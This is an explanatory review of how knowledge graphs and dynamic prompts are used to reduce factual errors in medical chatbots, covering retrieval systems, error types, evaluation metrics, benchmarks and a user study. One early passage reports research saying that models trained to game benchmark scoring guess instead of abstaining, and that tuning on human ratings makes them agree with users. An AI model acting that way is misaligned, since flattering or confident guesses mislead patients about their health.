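# Do knowledge graphs and dynamic prompts reduce factual errors in patient-facing medical chatbots?

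## How a medical chatbot uses a knowledge graph and a prompt

A medical chatbot is a computer program that discusses health in ordinary language, replying to a patient's questions or symptoms with information, advice or questions of its own. Current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. These models write fluently about medicine, but some of what they write is false. To reduce these errors, some developers add a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts, and have the program copy relevant facts into the model's input, or prompt, before the model replies. Some also rebuild the prompt for each patient at each turn of the conversation.

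Many people already take health questions to general-purpose chatbots. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason and 25% use them to work out what is causing symptoms. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults use AI monthly for health information, up from 17% two years earlier. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT.

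### How a language model writes a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines such a model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. In use, the model takes in text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete, without checking at any step whether the sentence is true. For example, after the words "common symptoms of flu include", the token "fever" gets a high probability because it so often follows such words in the training text.

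A false sentence can therefore come out as smoothly as a true one. The usual name for this is hallucination: content stated as fact that is false or that the evidence does not support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain it by starting from an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this sorting if one treats a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that sorts badly will also write badly, and on a test set made half of valid statements and half of random errors the relation is roughly

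error rate in generated text ≳ 2 × misclassification rate

The full inequality subtracts two terms from the right-hand side. They are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and when the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

The relation matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can't learn from rules as it can spelling. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has completed only its first training stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. In medicine, many documents mention fever as a symptom of flu, but very few may give the right dose of a rarely used drug in kidney failure, and nobody could work out that dose from the drug's name. If the analysis applies to medicine, a model is most likely to invent plausible answers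 about rare facts like this dose, and outside facts could help most with them.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no such errors, and developers could in principle use the later stages of training to teach more abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that tuning models on human ratings can also cause errors, because raters prefer replies that agree with them. A patient already convinced of a diagnosis would find it hard to notice that a chatbot was only agreeing. The same paper reports a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input, though the proof does not establish how often models hallucinate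 on ordinary patient questions. It also cites evidence that larger models have fairly reliable internal signals of their own uncertainty, which developers could use.

### Facts stored as a graph

A knowledge graph joins entities with labelled relations. In medicine, the entities are symptoms, diseases, drugs and tests. Each fact in the graph is a triplet, written as (head entity, relation, tail entity). *Augmented non-hallucinating large language models as medical information curators* (Gilbert, Kather and Hogan, 2024) gives the example of COVID-19 joined to fever by the relation "has symptom", which as a triplet is (COVID-19, has symptom, fever). Fever is a one-hop neighbour of COVID-19 because a single relation joins them. Fever will also have relations to influenza, malaria and paracetamol, and a program can follow these relations from one entity to the next.

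A person can inspect, correct or delete a single fact in a graph, which nobody can easily do with a fact in a language model. A query for the symptoms of COVID-19 returns the same list until someone edits the graph. But graphs are rigid, and Gilbert and colleagues concede that they are sometimes gross simplifications. For example, a bare triplet such as (ibuprofen, treats, joint pain) leaves out who should not take ibuprofen.

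In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches outside material and adds it to the language model's prompt before the model answers. Text retrieval fetches passages of prose, usually those most similar to the question, such as a paragraph from a warfarin leaflet. Graph retrieval fetches triplets or paths from a knowledge graph, such as the triplet (ibuprofen, interacts with, warfarin). Both are meant to ground the answer, which means tying it to the supplied evidence instead of the model's memory alone.

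Gilbert and colleagues argue that a knowledge graph and a language model make up for each other's weaknesses. They rate hallucination as high for a language model alone and absent for a graph alone, but they consider a graph alone hard to use and unable to interpret context. Their paper is a viewpoint with no experiment, and it deals mainly with the records that health professionals keep, not with advice to patients. Although its title includes the word "non-hallucinating", they accept that combined systems may still produce important inaccuracies, and they list no gain from the combination for outdated information or bias. Even if the graph invents nothing, the reply still might, because the language model writes it. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis of errors also covers models with search and retrieval.

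### From a patient's message to a reply

Suppose a 58-year-old woman writes, "I take warfarin for an irregular heartbeat. My knee has been sore and swollen since a hike on Saturday. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and adding ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding, so she should not take it without first asking a doctor or pharmacist. The steps below broadly follow those of MedRef, a research system that Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enhancing Medical Dialogue Generation through Knowledge Refinement and Dynamic Prompt Adjustment*.

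The program first finds the entities in the message: warfarin, irregular heartbeat, knee pain, swelling and ibuprofen. Patients' words often differ from those in the graph, so the program may have to translate "irregular heartbeat" into "atrial fibrillation" to find a match. Other words are ambiguous. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of "cold", which can refer to a runny nose or a temperature, or be part of another term, such as "cold sores".

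The program then fetches the triplets around these entities. For the woman's message, these might include (ibuprofen, treats, joint pain), (ibuprofen, interacts with, warfarin) and (gout, has symptom, joint swelling), along with many that are irrelevant to her question, such as (ibuprofen, treats, period pain). Sun and colleagues say that retrieval often brings in such irrelevant knowledge and that it makes replies worse. The program therefore filters the triplets and keeps a small selection. But if the filter keeps the triplet about joint pain and drops the one about warfarin, the prompt will contain evidence for the wrong answer.

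The program also chooses a demonstration, an example conversation or solved question for the model to follow. For the woman with the knee problem, it might choose a stored consultation in which a doctor asked a patient with a sprained ankle about other medicines before suggesting a painkiller. The example can show the model how long a reply should be and when to ask a question rather than give advice. But advice that was safe for the patient in the example may not be safe for her.

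The program then assembles the prompt. In MedRef, the prompt contains an instruction, the conversation so far with its medical entities, the evidence and the demonstration. The evidence consists of the surviving triplets and a prediction of what the reply should mention and what type it should be, such as an inquiry or a diagnosis. This is a dynamic prompt because the program chooses the facts and demonstrations separately for each patient or turn. If the woman adds that she fell on the knee, the next prompt can add facts about injury and bleeding. A fixed prompt would contain the same instruction and examples for her as for a teenager with acne.

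The language model then writes the reply token by token, as before. Because the text it continues now includes the triplet about ibuprofen and warfarin, a warning should be more likely, though it is not guaranteed.

### Four kinds of error

The reply to the woman could still go wrong in several ways, and a system that fixes one of them may not fix the others.

The chatbot's answer could contain a false statement, such as "ibuprofen has no effect on bleeding". Anyone with a pharmacology reference can check this without knowing anything about the patient.

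It could contain a statement that the evidence does not support. "You have torn a cartilage" might be true, but nothing in her message or the triplets shows it. *CuraView* (2026), which presents a system for detecting errors in hospital discharge summaries, has a category for wholly invented events, such as an appendectomy that never took place. The patient's record may contain nothing that contradicts the operation, so the only warning sign is the lack of evidence for it.

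An omission is harder to spot because every statement in the answer may be true. For example, "Rest the knee, put ice on it and keep it raised" is sound advice for a strain, and someone checking the reply sentence by sentence would find no error. But it leaves out essential information for a patient on warfarin, whose swollen joint may be bleeding inside and needs prompt medical attention.

The reply could also say something that is generally true but wrong for this patient. "Ibuprofen works well for a sore, swollen knee" holds for most adults, but acting on it could put this patient in hospital. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of language models for medical reasoning, makes the related point that automated fact-checking has to establish whether a medical fact is correct, clinically applicable, and valid in the specific context.

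Sun and colleagues give an example of poor fit from a real consultation. A 22-year-old woman reported blood in her stool and, when the doctor asked, said she had no pain and had never had haemorrhoids. Given the conversation up to that point, an earlier system named DFMed produced the question "Do you have hemorrhoids?" Sun and colleagues count this as a contradiction of what the patient had said. But the human doctor's next message also raised haemorrhoids as a possibility, as did MedRef's, and this was reasonable because a person who has never had them can have them now. DFMed's mistake was to repeat a question she had just answered. Judging fit to a patient requires this kind of clinical interpretation, and two careful judges could disagree about it, though they would not disagree about ibuprofen and bleeding.

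Researchers classify chatbot errors differently. Kalai and colleagues use a common division between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) sorts medical hallucinations into five groups and counts both falsehoods and conflicts with the user's input as "factual errors". *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) has seven categories and separates false or outdated medical facts from neglect or distortion of the context provided. Neither medical scheme has a category for omitting essential advice. One study's "hallucination rate" may include errors that another study didn't count.

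### The accuracy claim and the fit claim

Sun and colleagues write that their design yields "accurate, contextually grounded, and patient-specific responses". This combines two claims, that grounding replies in retrieved facts reduces false clinical content and that dynamic prompts make replies suit the individual patient. Much of their testing measured how closely replies resembled a doctor's, but a high similarity score does not establish either claim, because a good answer can differ from the one a particular doctor wrote.

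Testing whether the graph improves accuracy requires comparing the same language model's answers to the same questions with and without it, with clinicians checking for false and unsupported statements. So many documents warn against taking ibuprofen with warfarin that a good model may well give the warning without the graph. Questions about less widely documented facts would better show whether the graph helps. The graph would also have to outperform text retrieval, which can supply the same warning from a leaflet.

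The fit claim depends on information that a general medical graph does not contain. The graph links ibuprofen to warfarin, but only the woman's message shows that she takes warfarin. Some products now also use a patient's medical records. In July 2026, OpenAI began letting US users connect their records to ChatGPT, and it warns them that the records may still list a medication they have stopped taking. If the woman had stopped taking warfarin a year ago and not mentioned it, a chatbot using such a record could advise her against ibuprofen because of a drug she no longer takes, even if it described the interaction correctly and cited a source for every sentence.

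## How factual errors in medical answers are measured

Researchers look for errors in a chatbot's medical answer either by comparing it with a reference answer, usually written by a doctor, or by asking a judge whether it is right. Comparison is faster because a program can do it in a fraction of a second. Much of the testing of MedRef used comparison.

### Word overlap

BLEU, developed for machine translation, and ROUGE, developed for summarization, score an output by the words it shares with the reference. BLEU-1 is the share of the output's words that also appear in the reference, and BLEU-2 and BLEU-4 add runs of up to two and four words. A brevity penalty lowers the score of any output shorter than the reference, because an output with only a few words likely to match could otherwise score very well. ROUGE-1 originally measured the share of the reference's words that appear in the output,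 but many papers now report an average of that share and the one used in BLEU-1.

Suppose the reference answer for the woman on warfarin is "You should not take ibuprofen with warfarin." Two possible outputs would score as follows.

| Output | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-1 (averaged form) |
|---|---|---|
| "You should take ibuprofen with warfarin." | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| "Avoid that painkiller while you are on a blood thinner." | 0.10 | 0.12 |

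The first output could put her in hospital, but all six of its words appear in the reference. The second gives the right advice but shares only the word "you" with the reference. Counting longer runs of words barely helps, because four of the five word pairs in the first output also match.

In *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) note that overlap scores tend to fail when two texts mean the same thing in different words, as with abbreviations and synonyms. Scores such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of meaning instead of words. They handle synonyms better, but Warner and colleagues point out that they lack a language model's knowledge of the world.

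Length also affects the scores. On one of their two datasets, Sun and colleagues found that the general-purpose model GPT-4o beat MedRef on BLEU but did much worse at naming the same medical entities as the doctor. They attribute this to GPT-4o's wordy replies, which can pick up extra matches by chance. That can't be the whole explanation, because BLEU divides the number of matches by the length of the output, so padding should lower the score. But BLEU's brevity penalty penalizes only short replies, so a terse system can lose points that a wordy one keeps.

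### Entity-F1

Entity-F1 ignores ordinary words and compares only the medical entities in the two texts. It combines two fractions:

precision = entities in both texts ÷ entities in the output

recall = entities in both texts ÷ entities in the reference

entity-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the consultation about blood in the stool, the doctor's first reply asked about pain and haemorrhoids. If a chatbot asked about haemorrhoids and constipation instead, one of its two entities would match the doctor's reply, so precision would be 0.5. It would have found one of the doctor's two entities, so recall and entity-F1 would also be 0.5. Yet constipation is reasonable to ask about, because hard stools can cause bleeding, and MedRef's own reply in this case asked about them.

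The score would still be 0.5 if the chatbot had written "Haemorrhoids are contagious, and constipation prevents them." The sentence "Haemorrhoids always cause pain" would score 1.0 because it contains exactly the doctor's two entities, but it is false, since haemorrhoids are often painless. Entity-F1 measures whether the chatbot raised the same topics as the doctor. Sun and colleagues describe it as a measure of "entity-level accuracy", which is fair only if accuracy means agreement with that doctor's choice of topics.

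The list of entities also limits which errors the score can measure. MedDG, one of the two collections of consultations in Sun and colleagues' tests, labels 160 entities, covering diseases, symptoms, medications, examinations and attributes. If the scoring program recognises only those, a chatbot's score does not fall when it recommends a dangerous drug outside the list.

### Clinician ratings and must-have statements

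People with medical training can recognise both a good paraphrase and a dangerous missing "not". Sun and colleagues asked medical master's and doctoral students to rate replies from 1 to 5 for fluency, knowledge accuracy and overall quality. The real doctors' replies averaged only 3.75 for knowledge accuracy, which could mean that some contained errors or that the students rarely gave a 5. If there were errors, chatbots earned higher overlap scores for resembling flawed replies. Sun and colleagues give no figure for how closely the raters agreed.

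Other researchers divide answers into single facts and judge each one. *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) uses questions that patients had typed to K Health, an online clinical service. Doctors wrote answers to 201 of them, and a separate group, with suggestions from GPT-4, split these answers into 1,589 statements. The doctors then marked 892 as "must have", meaning essential to an adequate answer, and the other 697 as "nice to have".

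For the woman with the sore knee, the must-have statements might be that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, that she should ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking it, and that a swollen joint in someone on warfarin needs prompt attention. That ice can ease swelling would be nice to have. Manes and colleagues compute two scores from such a list:

comprehensiveness = must-have statements the answer conveys ÷ all must-have statements

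hallucination count = reference statements, of either kind, that the answer contradicts

The reply "Rest the knee, put ice on it and keep it raised" contradicts nothing, so its hallucination count is zero, the best possible score. Its comprehensiveness is also zero because it conveys none of the three must-have statements. Manes and colleagues acknowledge that an empty reply would get the same two scores, so the hallucination count means little without the comprehensiveness score.

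In one example from Manes and colleagues, the doctors' answer warned that combining Buspar, an anxiety drug, with the antidepressant Zoloft may increase the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. A model replied that there were no known major interactions, which counts as one contradiction. The researchers suspect that public medical sources did not mention the risk and that the model treated the omission as evidence that the combination was safe.

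The hallucination count can miss many errors because it covers only what the doctors wrote. If a chatbot invents a dose for a drug that the reference never mentions, the count stays at zero because the dose contradicts no reference statement. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, avoid this by also splitting the chatbot's answer into statements and having medical residents and fellows judge each one. Their annotators marked a statement as factual if it agreed with the expert answer or with established medical knowledge. They marked it as non-factual if it contradicted either, or if they found it implausible or impossible to verify, so the non-factual group includes both false and unsupported statements. The annotators scored completeness separately, giving each must-have statement 1 point if the answer covered it fully, 0.5 if partly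 and 0 if not at all.

Models with similar factuality scores can differ in completeness. *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks* (2024) reports K-QA scores for two older models, using "factuality" to mean that an answer does not contradict the reference. GPT-4 scored 92.5% on factuality and GPT-3.5 scored 92.0%, but on completeness GPT-4 led by 81.0% to 71.4%. Counting only false statements would have missed nearly all of the difference between them.

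Such scores are hard to compare across papers. Manes and colleagues found that GPT-4 covered only 57.5% of must-have statements on the same benchmark, and the prompt, the model version or the judge could explain the gap. Scores also depend on the unit. The lowest "hallucination rate" in their results is 15.4, which means about 15 contradictions per 100 questions, or about 2% of all the statements the doctors wrote. Kim and colleagues report factuality both by statement and by whole response, and a response counts as factual only if every statement in it is. An answer with 19 true statements and one false one scores 95% on the first measure and zero on the second.

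### How far experts agree

All of this assumes that two qualified people would give the same verdict. Simple percentage agreement exaggerates how often they do, because two people who both tick "factual" nearly every time will often agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa are similar statistics.

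Kim and colleagues collected 80,482 expert annotations and had a second annotator repeat a random sample of them, including 972 judgements of factuality. Inter-annotator agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.742 for completeness but 0.512 for factuality (95% confidence interval 0.372 to 0.636). They call the agreement on factuality moderate.

Experts can agree on most statements and still have an alpha of about 0.5. Suppose two doctors each read the same 200 statements and each marks 20 as false. If they chose those 20 at random, they would disagree on about 36 statements. If they actually disagree on 18, alpha is about 0.5, even though they agree on the other 182. But only 11 of the 20 statements that each doctor marked as false were also marked as false by the other.

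A chatbot's reported error rate depends a good deal on who marks its answers. Comparisons between systems are more reliable if the same person marks all of them, because that person's strictness then affects every system's score. In Kim and colleagues' study, each annotator judged all four responses to a question without knowing which model had written each one or whether it had used retrieved passages.

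Annotators probably agree more easily on whether an answer is complete than on whether it is accurate, because they check completeness against a fixed list. In K-QA, three physicians judged whether answers conveyed, contradicted or left out given statements, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.70. Judging whether a new sentence is true requires annotators to use their own medical knowledge, and doctors differ in what they know and how much imprecision they accept.

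### Language models as judges

Expert marking is slow and expensive. Just writing the 201 reference answers for K-QA took about 400 hours of doctors' time and cost roughly $26,000. Many researchers now use a second language model to judge the chatbot's answer, given the question and the reference answer.

Manes and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could check answers against a list of statements, using 402 statements. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three physicians 83.0% of the time, and pairs of physicians agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. This is good evidence for using a model for this kind of check, but much weaker evidence that a model can judge whether an unlisted claim is true. The judge model may also share the chatbot's factual errors.

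The way answers are scored can change the result. *ReGraM* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers medical questions from a small region of a knowledge graph. The researchers had GPT-4o rate how similar each short answer was to the reference answer, and they counted ratings of at least 0.8 as correct. A different cut-off would change how many of the same answers counted as correct.

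Warner and colleagues used two judge models for most of their open-ended tests, to limit the bias of either one. They chose the judges partly through blind comparisons, in which people looked at the cases where the candidates disagreed most. One candidate, Gemini 3 Flash, was far too lenient when it had to give a number, so they used it only for other kinds of verdict. A prompt they wrote for one benchmark asks the judge four separate yes-or-no questions:

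- whether the answer makes the same core claim as the reference
- whether it includes the necessary details
- whether it adds claims that could affect its correctness
- whether it contains a clearly false or unsafe claim

Under the prompt, missing information alone is not a critical error, so the judge records it under the question about details. A single score out of ten would not distinguish missing information from critical errors.

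A judge can also repeat mistakes in the reference. A physician who reviewed samples from four question sets for Warner and colleagues found a question about a missing electrocardiogram. For another question, about treating a large infected swelling near the anus in a diabetic patient, the reference answer was surgical drainage, although the patient should also have antibiotics. Warner and colleagues found that some newer models can correct a poor reference, and they regard this as both a benefit and a problem. A judge that overrules the reference may be right, but its score then depends on the judge's own answer to the question.

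### MedHallu, Med-HALT and HealthBench

Three benchmarks appear often in claims about medical hallucination, and each tests something different.

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can recognise a wrong answer. The researchers had a language model write a plausible wrong answer to each of 10,000 questions based on medical research abstracts. They graded an item as "hard" if the wrong answer fooled all three checking models. The model under test reads an answer and decides whether it is hallucinated. Its score is the F1 of these decisions and does not involve entities.

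Their definition of hallucination is very broad. About 76% of the wrong answers involve misinterpreting the question, and only 0.5% involve invented evidence. In one example, the question is whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the "hallucinated" answer is that vitamin C is water-soluble and is involved in immune function. That is true, but it doesn't answer the question. Another category covers incomplete answers, which most studies would call omissions. These were the hardest to detect, and one model caught only 54% of them.

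GPT-4o, the best model in the study, scored 0.737 overall and 0.625 on hard items. When Pandit and colleagues gave it the relevant source text, its overall score rose to 0.877, and 12 of the other 13 models also improved. This supports the idea behind grounding, but the researchers supplied text that they knew contained the answer, while a real chatbot has to find it. All of these models are now old, so the effect of the source text is more informative than the scores.

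A good score on MedHallu does not show that a model itself writes few false statements. Lee and colleagues used the benchmark's questions differently. They had their system write its own answers and scored those. "MedHallu results" in different papers may therefore measure different things.

Med-HALT uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model resists wrong answers. Its False Confidence Test shows the model a proposed answer and checks whether the model endorses it too readily. In the None of the Above test, every listed option is wrong and the model has to say so. A third test uses fake questions. Warner and colleagues ran the first two tests, with a total of 11,076 questions. Giving OpenAI's gpt-oss models more time to reason improved their results on all but two benchmarks in the suite, and one of the exceptions was the None of the Above test. Extra reasoning may not help much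 when the right response is to reject every option. These tests also don't measure how a model responds when patients ask questions in their own words, without a list of possible answers.

Of the three benchmarks, OpenAI's HealthBench is the closest to a patient's use of a chatbot. It contains 5,000 health conversations, most of them synthetic. 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote its 48,562 marking criteria, which cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions. A judge model marks which criteria a reply meets. Some conversations test whether the chatbot recognises an emergency or asks for missing information. A reply to the woman on warfarin could lose marks for failing to warn her, which could not happen on MedHallu or Med-HALT. But a higher total might come from clearer writing or more complete advice without any drop in false statements,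 so only the separate accuracy score directly measures factual error.

In May 2026, Warner and colleagues ranked HealthBench among the hardest of their open-ended tests. Its hardest 1,000 conversations, which OpenAI selected because leading models then scored below 32%, were about as difficult as the toughest exam questions in the suite. GPT-5.2 had the highest win rate across the open-ended tests, at 0.64. This is the weighted share of head-to-head comparisons it won, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-5.2 misinforms patients. GPT-5.2 is about a year old, and newer models have probably improved on these results. Warner and colleagues also used a cheaper judge than OpenAI's, so their HealthBench scores may not match those OpenAI publishes.

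### From a correct answer to a correct decision

A patient still has to describe the problem well enough to get a good answer, understand the answer and act on it. None of the scores above measure whether patients can do this. Kim and colleagues cite a randomised study of diagnostic reasoning as evidence that better output does not necessarily lead even clinicians to better decisions.

In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested chatbots with members of the public. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in a control group, any source the person chose.

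Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures they did no better than the control group.

These models date from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking patients about details they have left out. Still, the drop of some 60 percentage points between the model alone and the person using it is far larger than most of the differences researchers report between systems. Bean and colleagues attribute this drop to the interaction between people and models. They also tried simulated patients, but neither those simulations nor standard tests of medical knowledge predicted how badly the real participants would do.

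## Finding relevant facts in a medical knowledge graph

Before a chatbot can use facts from a knowledge graph, a program has to find the part of the graph relevant to the patient's message. It usually does this in four steps, and an error in one step affects every later one. Here are the steps for the message from the woman on warfarin.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
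| Extract entities | Her message | "warfarin", "irregular heartbeat", "sore knee", "ibuprofen" | If she adds "no fever", "fever" joins the list |
| Link entities to the graph | These phrases | The nodes for warfarin, atrial fibrillation, knee pain and ibuprofen | "Irregular heartbeat" matches no node |
| Collect neighbours | The nodes | Triplets such as (ibuprofen, interacts with, warfarin) | The triplet she needs lies one relation too far away |
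| Convert triplets to text | The triplets | Sentences such as "Ibuprofen interacts with warfarin" | A sentence lacks a condition or reverses a relation |

### UMLS, PrimeKG and CMeKG

Many medical graphs draw on the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) maintains. NLM's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026) lists about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 source vocabularies. Because each concept has about five names on average, a program can recognise that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing. But coverage depends heavily on language. In the 2025 release, 61.2% of the names were English and only 1.6% were German, according to NLM's *Statistics*.

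UMLS mainly serves to connect medical vocabularies, and developers often use only a small part of it. *Leveraging Knowledge Graph-Enhanced LLMs for Context-Aware Medical Consultation* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph built from UMLS with about 250,000 triplets and 20,000 entities, less than 1% of UMLS concepts.

PrimeKG, from researchers at Harvard, combines 20 biomedical resources and covers about 17,000 diseases with roughly four million relations. It records which drugs treat a disease and which ones patients with it should avoid. It also contains many facts about genes and proteins, which few patients ask about.

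CMeKG is a Chinese-language graph of clinical medicine. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (*HyKGE*, 2023 preprint) merged it with two other Chinese graphs. The merged graph has about 1.29 million entities and 3.57 million relations, covering diseases, symptoms, drugs, and methods of diagnosis and treatment. It averages fewer than three relations per entity, so a disease can be in the graph with very few facts attached.

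### From the patient's words to graph nodes

To extract entities, many systems use a small model trained on text in which people have marked the medical terms. It returns a list of terms without the words around them. When the young woman with blood in her stool denied pain and haemorrhoids, a simple extractor would have returned both terms, and the program would have fetched facts about painful conditions as if she had one. A patient who writes "My mother had gout" would cause the same problem. Developers can add a step that marks each entity as present, absent or belonging to someone else, but Jiang and colleagues describe no such step. Researchers usually score the final answer and not the list of entities, so it is hard to know how often negated symptoms are treated as present.

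The program then has to find the node for each phrase, a step called entity linking. The system in *MidMed* (2023) searches the conversation for the exact names of diseases in its graph. This rarely picks a wrong disease, but it finds nothing when patients use a lay name or describe symptoms because they don't know which disease they have.

HyKGE instead matches phrases to nodes by meaning. A model turns each phrase and each node name into a list of numbers, and the program picks the node whose numbers are most similar to the phrase's, if the similarity exceeds 0.7. This can match "irregular heartbeat" to "atrial fibrillation". It can also match a phrase to a node that is merely related, because terms such as "high blood sugar" and "low blood sugar" appear in similar contexts. Lowering the threshold would match more lay phrases but also produce more wrong matches.

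Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, first search for node names that appear word for word in the question, then split the question into words and look those up. If these steps find fewer than three candidates, their program also accepts node names whose spelling is at least 75% similar to part of the question. This helps with typing errors, but it can also match terms that are spelled alike and differ in meaning. Their system works in Chinese, but in English the same rule would give "hypoglycaemia" and "hyperglycaemia" a similarity of 89%, so a question about one could retrieve facts about the other if the graph contained only one of them.

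### One hop, two hops and more

One-hop retrieval returns every triplet that contains a linked entity. This is enough for the woman's question if the graph links ibuprofen directly to warfarin. But a graph may store the interaction between their drug classes instead, as (anti-inflammatory drugs, interact with, anticoagulants). One-hop retrieval misses that triplet because it contains neither of her drugs. Two-hop retrieval goes from ibuprofen to its class, and then to the interaction triplet.

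A second hop adds many more facts. If every entity had 30 neighbours, one hop from ibuprofen would return 30 triplets and a second hop up to 900 more, most of them irrelevant to her knee. HyKGE limits this by collecting only chains of relations that join two of the linked entities, since a fact that connects two things in the question is more likely to matter. Jiang and colleagues varied the maximum length of these chains from one relation to five. At five, the program found more than 1,000 chains. Scores on medical exam questions first rose and then fell as the limit increased, and with long chains the model did worse than with no retrieval.

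Adding more facts can make results worse, even when those facts are only one hop away in the graph. MedRef's scores fell when Sun and colleagues replaced its filter with a random choice of one-hop triplets.

### Turning triplets into text

Programs usually convert triplets to text with a fixed sentence pattern for each relation. In *MidMed*, the program puts "the recommended medicine is" before the names of the drugs it found. HyKGE leaves its chains as entities joined by arrows. One of its example prompts links kidney stones to gastric ulcer because both involve a laboratory test of serum calcium. The language model has to infer that this link is not evidence that either condition causes the other.

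A pattern also turns an error in the graph into a sentence that states the error as fact. Park and colleagues include "Surgery is a lobectomy" among their examples of converted triplets. A lobectomy is a kind of surgery, so the triplet is backwards. This error is harmless, but the same mistake would turn the true statement "fluconazole raises warfarin levels" into "warfarin raises fluconazole levels", which sounds just as plausible.

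### HyKGE: drafting an answer first

Patients often leave out the words a program needs to find the right facts. In one of HyKGE's test questions, someone with stomach reflux after meals asks what medicine to take. The extractor finds only one entity in the question, so there is no second entity for a chain to connect it to.

HyKGE therefore has the language model first answer the question without the graph. The draft for this question mentioned stomach acid and two classes of drug that reduce it, and the extractor found 23 entities in it. The program keeps these entities but discards the draft's claims about them, which may be false. It then looks for chains among the entities from both the question and the draft. Here it found 125 chains, kept the ten that best matched the two texts, and gave them to the model with the original question. The draft had wrongly ruled out calcium carbonate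 as a treatment for reflux, and the final answer corrected this.

In the peer-reviewed version of *HyKGE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the method on two sets of Chinese medical exam questions. The table gives the percentage of questions that GPT-3.5 answered exactly right.

| Method | MMCU-Medical | CMB-Exam |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 43.52 | 38.40 |
| Plain graph retrieval | 38.74 | 38.00 |
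| HyKGE | 49.65 | 45.94 |
| HyKGE without the draft | 41.08 | 34.40 |
| HyKGE without the chains | 48.15 | 44.60 |

Plain graph retrieval and HyKGE without the draft each did worse than no retrieval on both sets. Jiang and colleagues attribute plain retrieval's poor results to irrelevant facts. With another model, Baichuan-13B, plain retrieval lowered the score on one set and raised it on the other.

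The last row of the table casts doubt on whether the graph's facts produced the gain. Without the chains, the model still received short descriptions of the entities, which the researchers had taken from Wikipedia and two Chinese encyclopaedias. Its scores fell by only about 1.5 points, close to the variation between repeated runs. Removing the descriptions and keeping the chains lowered them by about the same amount. On these questions, ordinary prose about the right entities seems to have worked nearly as well as triplets, and those entities were found using the draft.

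If the model's draft wrongly guesses that the woman on warfarin has a simple strain, the extra entities will be about strains, and the chains may fill the prompt with facts about rest and ice. The method is also slower, averaging 19.8 seconds per answer, against 7.4 without retrieval. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a current model would know more of the answers and might gain less.

Jiang and colleagues also write that HyKGE "greatly reduces hallucinations". They base this claim on two automatic scores. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and a false statement can be very predictable if it is fluent. The other score measures how much of the retrieved material reappears in the answer, so copying a wrong triplet would improve it. Twenty medical experts rated whether the retrieved facts were relevant, but not whether the answers were true.

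### ILlama: converting the graph in advance

ILlama, the system that Park and colleagues built on their UMLS graph, prepares the graph for searching before patients ask questions. A program divides the graph into 254,500 overlapping pieces. Each has a central triplet, such as (lung cancer, has symptom, fatigue), and its one-hop neighbours, such as other symptoms, causes and tests. The program turns each piece into a document of about 130 tokens and stores a numerical representation of its meaning. When a patient asks a question, the program fetches the 50 documents closest in meaning, and a second model picks the best ten. A version of Llama that the researchers trained on real online consultations then writes the reply.

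This design doesn't need to extract entities from the patient's message, so a lay phrase doesn't have to match a node. The search still has to find the right document, and medical documents are worded differently from patients' questions. Park and colleagues therefore had a language model write patient-style questions for the documents and trained the search on them. In their retrieval test, the ten documents retrieved included about 77% of the relevant ones.

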